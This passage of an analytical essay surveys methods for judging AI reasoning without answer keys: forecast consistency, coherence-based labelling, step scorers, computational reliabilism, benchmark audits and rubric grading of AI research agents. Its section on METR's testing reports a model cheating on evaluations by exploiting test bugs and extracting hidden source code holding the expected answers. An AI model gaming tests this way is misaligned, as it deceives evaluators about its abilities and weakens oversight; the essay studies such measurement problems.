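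The strike example shows why correction may not help. The corrected forecasts are about 0.60 and 0.40. If the strike ends, correction lowers the total squared error of the two forecasts from 0.34 to 0.31. If it continues, the total falls from 0.74 to 0.73. The pair improves either way, but someone who asked only whether the strike would end now has a forecast of 0.60 instead of 0.70, which is worse if it does end. This can happen because the inconsistency showed that at least one forecast was wrong, but not which one.

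Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, looked for that missing information in the reasoning behind each forecast. They confirmed that simply replacing forecasts with consistent ones can reduce accuracy. They therefore trained a second model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. This improved consistency and accuracy, and none of the alternatives they tried matched it on both.

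It is less clear how inconsistent current models are. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on the website questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models correctly handle related bets, such as bets on mutually exclusive outcomes, and calls this ability largely mature. Yuan and colleagues, however, describe inconsistency as a critical limitation of systems that rival expert forecasters. The answer probably depends on which relationships researchers test and how they ask the questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also describes several studies in which further training made models' probabilities more coherent.

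### Labels that predict one another

Another method uses coherence to produce answers, not just to check them. Developers often train a model on examples that people have labelled, such as solutions marked right or wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) instead had models label the examples by searching for the most coherent set of labels.

Their score has two parts. *Mutual predictability* measures how confidently the model can predict each label after seeing all the others, much as C. I. Lewis thought that each claim in a coherent set makes the others more probable. If the labels mark correct solutions as true and incorrect ones as false, the model can recognise the pattern and predict the next label. If they are random, it can't. But a set in which every label is "true" is also very predictable, so the score subtracts a penalty for each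 contradiction, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true:

score = *a* × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

The number *a* sets the balance between the two parts. There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. At first it also keeps some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice.

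Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on an answer key. The first group was 77.0% accurate at checking mathematical solutions, against 78.1% for models trained on the answer key, and 90.9% accurate at recognising common misconceptions, against 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, models trained on the coherent labels scored 68.0%, against 65.5% for models trained on labels from ordinary human annotators. The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the answers, so they deleted the answers from the data and ran the experiment again. One of them also repeated it with separate code.

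Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The model had to label the better poem in each pair without being told about this preference. Its labels matched the preference no better than chance. They conclude that the method can find a concept only if it is *salient* to the model, meaning that the model already tends to organise such examples by it.

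*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects coherence with simplicity mathematically. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the probability the model assigns to all of them together. In information theory, more probable outcomes can have shorter descriptions. An outcome with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits on average in a long message. The most coherent answers therefore have the shortest description when the model's probabilities determine the encoding. On this account, optimizing for coherence succeeds if the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produced the data.

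Dependence on a language is a problem here, as it is for Kolmogorov complexity. The preference for sunny poems is easy to state in English but not simple for the model, just as "grue" is simple only for people who grew up with the word. Two models with different training could also give different sets of labels the highest coherence score. Norton could add that the explanation replaces a general trust in coherence with a fact about how well a particular model's predictions match a particular subject.

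A more worrying failure occurs when a concept other than truth is salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind, including a less compute-intensive substitute for Wen and colleagues' search. One test used political statements from a fact-checking website, chosen so that a statement's accuracy was unrelated to the political side it favoured. Most methods sorted the statements by political side even when the instructions specified accuracy.

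Other tests removed different advantages of the usual test data. In one, nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as might happen when looking for rare malicious code among harmless commands. Another mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgments to see whether the methods would be confident only about the mathematics. None of the methods did reliably well on any of the three problems. Combining several sets of predictions, or adding some easy examples with known answers, helped only partly.

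Labels that sort statements by politics can be as coherent as labels that sort them by truth. Canavan and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had an answer key, but someone using the method without one would see a high score in both cases.

### Scorers trained on mathematics

Researchers can also use examples to train a model to recognise good reasoning. A *process reward model* reads a solution and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The score is meant to reflect whether the step is correct and follows from the steps before it, so it measures something like local coherence.

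One use is *weighted voting*. Suppose a model solves a problem five times. Three solutions give the answer A and two give B, so A wins an ordinary vote. In a weighted vote, a process reward model scores every step, and each solution's weight is its lowest step score. If the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for the A solutions and 0.9 and 0.8 for the B solutions, B wins by 1.7 to 0.7.

Most of these scorers learned from mathematics. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested how they do elsewhere, using about 150 college-level multiple-choice questions in each of 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. The table shows its accuracy with ordinary voting and how many percentage points two scorers added:

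| Subject | Ordinary voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The Qwen scorer's gain is about seven questions out of 150 in mathematics and about half a question in law and philosophy. Both scorers also helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions often involve calculation.

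Zeng and colleagues then trained their own scorer, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects. To label tens of thousands of solutions, they had a larger model find the first bad step in each. They gave it the correct answer and a definition of a good step as one that is accurate, easy to verify, fits the preceding steps and makes reasonable progress. In a small sample, they agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution had no bad steps. When they removed both the answer and the definition, agreement fell to 7%. The experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more, but VersaPRM learned to recognise good reasoning from labels produced with an answer key.

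After the training, VersaPRM improved on ordinary voting by 7.9% in law, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen scorer in the same test, and it did better than the mathematical scorers in every subject. Zeng and colleagues also trained one scorer on the mathematical part of their data and another on an equally large mixture of subjects. The scorer trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the improvement didn't come only from new training questions that resembled the test questions.

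They also tried starting from a model specialised in mathematics, but the resulting scorer was worse, which they attribute to its limited knowledge of other subjects. This fits Boyd's view that judgments of plausibility depend on background theories. A scorer may need to know some law, for example, to see whether one step in a legal argument follows from another.

*ContextPRM* (2025) makes a stronger claim for generality. It describes a scorer trained to judge whether each step fits its context, rather than whether the step is correct in isolation. The scorer improved accuracy across non-mathematical subjects, including when its training data came from a single subject. The paper attributes this to "universal principles of logical flow". If that is right, part of coherence transfers between subjects, and a single trained scorer can measure it.

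But *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) casts doubt on whether the benefit comes from scoring individual steps. It compared four kinds of scorer across 14 subjects. Among scorers that output only a number, those that judged every step did no better than those that judged only the final answer. Among scorers that wrote out an assessment first, those that judged every step were not competitive, while those that judged the final answer improved accuracy in every subject.

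Some scores work across many subjects, which counts against the strongest reading of Putnam's claim that such judgments are too specific to their topics to measure. Most of the successful scores relied on broad training, and researchers confirmed that they worked by testing them on questions with known answers. Simple formulas worked less consistently. The number of rules in a proof was a useful guide for one model's explanations but nearly useless for another's, and the negation check predicted accuracy on questions from forecasting websites but not on questions drawn from the news. The check on conditional probabilities, also a short formula, did work on both sets of questions, though only for forecasts and only on the few models tested.

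## Judging AI reasoning where there is no answer key

Zeng and colleagues knew that their step scorer worked in law because they had the answers to the law questions. Someone who uses a computer to forecast an epidemic, or asks an AI system to do new research, has no such answers. Checking the reasoning directly is often impractical, because the computer takes far more steps than a person could follow. *Computational reliabilism* adapts Goldman's theory to this situation by basing trust in a computer's results on outside signs that the process behind them is reliable.

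### Signs of reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the view for computer simulations. A scientist usually can't inspect every step of a large simulation. They hold that she is still justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable, and they describe four sources of evidence for this:

- Verification and validation: programmers check that the code solves the equations correctly, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
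- Robustness: different models of the same system give the same result.
- Past implementations: the techniques used in the simulation have worked before.
- Expert knowledge: specialists approve the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other treated the population of each area as uniform. The two predicted very similar peak times, although the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected. The similar timing is evidence that the predicted peak didn't come from a peculiarity of either model. But the modellers gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so an error there could have made both predictions wrong.

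Durán and Formanek ask more of the scientist than Goldman did. If she relies on a method of verification, she also needs reasons to think the method is reliable. Those reasons will depend on other methods, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer the question of where the chain ends. If it leads back to a method already used, the argument is epistemically circular in Alston's sense.

They also offer no measure of how much each source should count. They consider expert knowledge a weak source for most simulations but give it more weight in climate science, where there are too few data for thorough validation. Their list therefore resembles Kuhn's five criteria, which scientists can share but weigh differently.

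### Where a score applies

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to other algorithms, including those that learn from data. He groups the signs of reliability into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge and practice, and scrutiny by the communities concerned. To show that technical performance isn't enough, he discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its performance fell to chance. This suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

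Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing that a man is a criminal because the network classified him as one. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and a theory of crime that leaves these out has no scientific basis. The objection resembles Putnam's complaint about the infallible guru, whose followers have a perfect method but no good reason to trust it. Durán responds by treating fit with background knowledge as a sign of reliability.

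That seems to stretch the word "reliable". Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and the network did very well on its photographs. Background knowledge is more useful for predicting whether the network would do as well on other photographs. For instance, if the criminals' photographs had come from a different source than the rest, the network might have learned to recognise the source. A high score on one collection would then be no reason to trust the network on another.

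Durán accepts that algorithms may be reliable only "locally". His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment, so a hospital in Copenhagen couldn't rely on a success rate from New York. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes Durán's approach as frequentist, but he says he prefers to treat reliability as a propensity. Either way, a claim of reliability has to specify the range of patients and hospitals it covers.

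*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to people who work with AI systems. One sign that a human-AI team is reliable is *complementarity*, meaning that it makes fewer errors than either member would alone. Suppose a doctor misreads 12% of 1,000 old scans, an AI system misreads 10%, and together they misread 8%. Calculating these error rates requires the correct diagnosis for every scan, and the doctor doesn't have one for today's patient.

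Complementarity also only compares a team's performance with that of the doctor and the system alone, so a team can achieve it and still make many errors. A team that misreads 40% of scans achieves it if the doctor alone misreads 45% and the system alone misreads 42%. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat it as one sign among several, and only for a particular task. They also cite a review of more than 100 studies in which teams did not achieve it on average. Their approach lets a doctor act without knowing the correct answer to the current case, but it relies on correct answers to earlier cases.

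### How cheating changes a score

Even where researchers can check answers automatically, they may disagree about what counts as a success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

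When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored such attempts:

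| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How cheating is counted can change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, which suggests a time horizon below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which suggests a longer one. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 57%, but based on only seven tasks. In Sol's case, leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

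METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. So when the measurement failed, METR made a judgment of coherence by choosing the conclusion that best fitted its other evidence. That was sensible, but relying on the trend makes it harder to notice a model that departs from it.

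Better-protected tests would reduce the difference between the three figures, but they wouldn't settle what a successful exploit shows about a model's ability. An employer who wants working software has good reason to call Sol's extraction of the answer a failure, while a security expert worried about break-ins could reasonably count it as evidence of skill. Each can state a rule and apply it consistently, but they need different rules because they are asking different questions.

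### Faulty tests

Mistakes in the tests also make scores misleading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a well-known set of 500 programming problems. Each problem describes something to fix in open-source software. The model changes the code, and automatic tests that it cannot see determine whether the change is correct.

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

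- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for the repair of two others.
- The remaining seven problems had various other faults.

The sample was not random. Models are more likely to fail faulty problems, so the other 362 probably have a lower rate of faults. But even if those had no faults, the 82 faulty problems would be 16.4% of the full set. A flawless programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements might therefore score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

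Faulty tests had made models look worse than they were, but high scores could also be misleading, because models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a detail that the description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

Most of these faults are ordinary errors of measurement and don't arise from Einstein's unique situation or a shortage of cases. Any engineer who learns about "get_annotation" can see that the test is unfair, and can rewrite it or remove the problem. A naturalist can also point out that OpenAI found the faults by investigating, so people can correct a misleading success rate.

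Putnam could reply that the engineers had to judge what each description reasonably asked for. OpenAI says good tests should ignore "unimportant implementation details", but the engineers couldn't learn from the existing tests which details were unimportant. The engineers' judgments were also fallible. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem in 2024 to remove such faults, but many remained. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the news-summary site NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public problems.

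The audit supports Firth's point that people rely on their standards when they test anything. It doesn't support Putnam's further claim that judgments of reasonableness have no measurable reliability, because one could give engineers the same problems independently and count how often they agree about which tests are unfair. METR's difficulty is closer to what Putnam had in mind, since people who agree on all the facts about Sol's behaviour can still disagree about which attempts to count.

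### Research by AI agents

Scientific research is also difficult to judge because no automatic test can score a new idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested *agents*, AI systems that can use tools and work through many steps without supervision. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers' results weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

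One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's "personas" (stable patterns of behaviour) by changing its internal parameters. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, fixed problems with the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

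The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The reviewer of the personas paper objected that the agent had chosen five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, without a principled reason. The agent had also trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a high count might show only that the model had learned the vocabulary. The reviewer added that the paper was hard to follow and didn't show what the method could do that existing methods couldn't.

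In the other paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". He also thought the detection method the agent recommended instead largely copied published work.

Kirgis and colleagues also studied the agents' logs. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' initial ones, but abandoned them after small experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When reviews were unfavourable, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

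Two papers from one field are weak evidence about research in general. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. One said, in a comment not meant for the review, that the agent had missed the point of the reviewer's own paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and found most of the same failings, though this agent did use real data that had changed over time.

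Some of the objections don't depend on the reviewers' preferences, such as the objection that a few failed signals don't prove that all signals fail. There is more room to disagree about whether five hand-picked traits are enough or whether a result is interesting.

### Grading with a rubric

The reviewers filled in a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with a scale for each. A language model can also apply a rubric by reading the work and the criteria, then writing a verdict. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a model grader that received only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

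The model grader found many of the same faults as the experts. Its reviews also included the objections that the persona traits were "hand-picked", that it was unclear how a list of words could measure verbosity, and that six failed signals didn't show that white-box methods, which use a model's internal workings, had no advantage. In about fifteen rounds of review, it never recommended acceptance. But its verdict was mostly "weak reject", which was milder than the experts', and it listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts.

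The grader and the experts therefore agreed more about which faults the papers had than about how much the faults mattered. This is Kuhn's problem of weights. Dawes's research suggests a possible solution, in which the model identifies the faults and a fixed formula combines them. But Dawes could check his formulas against students' later marks, and these papers have no comparable outcome.

Weighting the four criteria equally would also have produced higher overall scores than the experts gave. On a scale from 0% (the lowest possible score) to 100% (the highest), equal weights give the personas paper 33% and the other paper 25%, while the experts' overall scores convert to 20% and 0%. One serious fault can make a paper's conclusion worthless, but adding up the scores lets other qualities compensate for it.

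It is also unclear whether the model grader could recognise good research, because a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts about both papers. A large sample can have the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. A grader that rejected every paper would then agree with either committee about 75% of the time, as often as the committees agreed with each other.

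Researchers therefore need to report agreement separately for good and bad work, and for each subject. Two papers about machine learning can't show whether a model would agree with historians about history. Grading also depends on the information the grader is given. The model that labelled steps for Zeng and colleagues did far worse without the correct answer and a definition of a good step. A grader of new research can be given the definition, but the correct answer isn't available.

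### Rubrics for particular subjects

A more specific rubric leaves less to the grader. "Are the experiments well designed?" requires almost as much judgment as the overall verdict. The reviews of the agents' papers suggest more precise questions:

- Did the author choose the traits from an established list?
- Did the author include a control model trained on general instructions?
- Did the author compare the detector with the published code for its rivals?
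- Did the author test it on data that had really changed, as well as on artificial changes?

A competent student or a language model could answer most of these questions, and two graders would probably agree. A naturalist would see this as formalisation subject by subject, which requires no single measure of reasonableness. Norton would expect the questions to differ between subjects because the relevant facts differ. Researchers could test such a rubric by taking sound papers, inserting known faults into some of them, and counting how often graders find the faults in each subject.

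Putnam would ask where the questions came from, and here experts thought of them after reading the papers. A rubric written beforehand might not have included a question about generalising from a few failed signals, because nobody knew the agent would make that mistake. A test with inserted faults likewise measures how well graders find the kinds of fault the researchers thought of. People also have to decide when to make an exception. For example, a paper on a newly discovered trait shouldn't lose marks because the trait isn't on an established list.

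Meehl's research on prediction suggests that a rubric can still be useful without anticipating everything. But Meehl's formulas deserved trust because they predicted outcomes such as whether prisoners reoffended. There is less reason to trust a rubric that only predicts what experts will say.

### Agreement with experts and truth

Suppose experts judge 80% of papers correctly, and a model gives the same yes-or-no verdict as they do 90% of the time. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if the experts were right every time the two disagreed, to 90%, if the experts were wrong every time. If nobody knows how often the experts are right, we can infer little from the 90% agreement about how often the model is right.

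A reviewer's verdict also depends on more than whether a paper's claims are true. The reviewer who gave the second paper the lowest possible score agreed, from his own experience, that the particular signals the agent had tried don't work. He rejected the paper because its general conclusion didn't follow, its recommended method wasn't new and its writing was confusing. A model trained to match his scores might learn to give higher scores for novelty and clear prose, which are good in a paper but don't make its claims more likely to be true.

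Some verdicts will eventually get an independent check. If somebody builds a detector that uses a model's internal signals and beats the older methods, that result will refute the agent's general conclusion, whatever the reviewers thought of the paper. Researchers could collect such cases to see which graders were right, as historians could with physicists' early judgments of general relativity. But the collection would leave out work that nobody followed up, and people are less likely to follow up work that graders have rejected.
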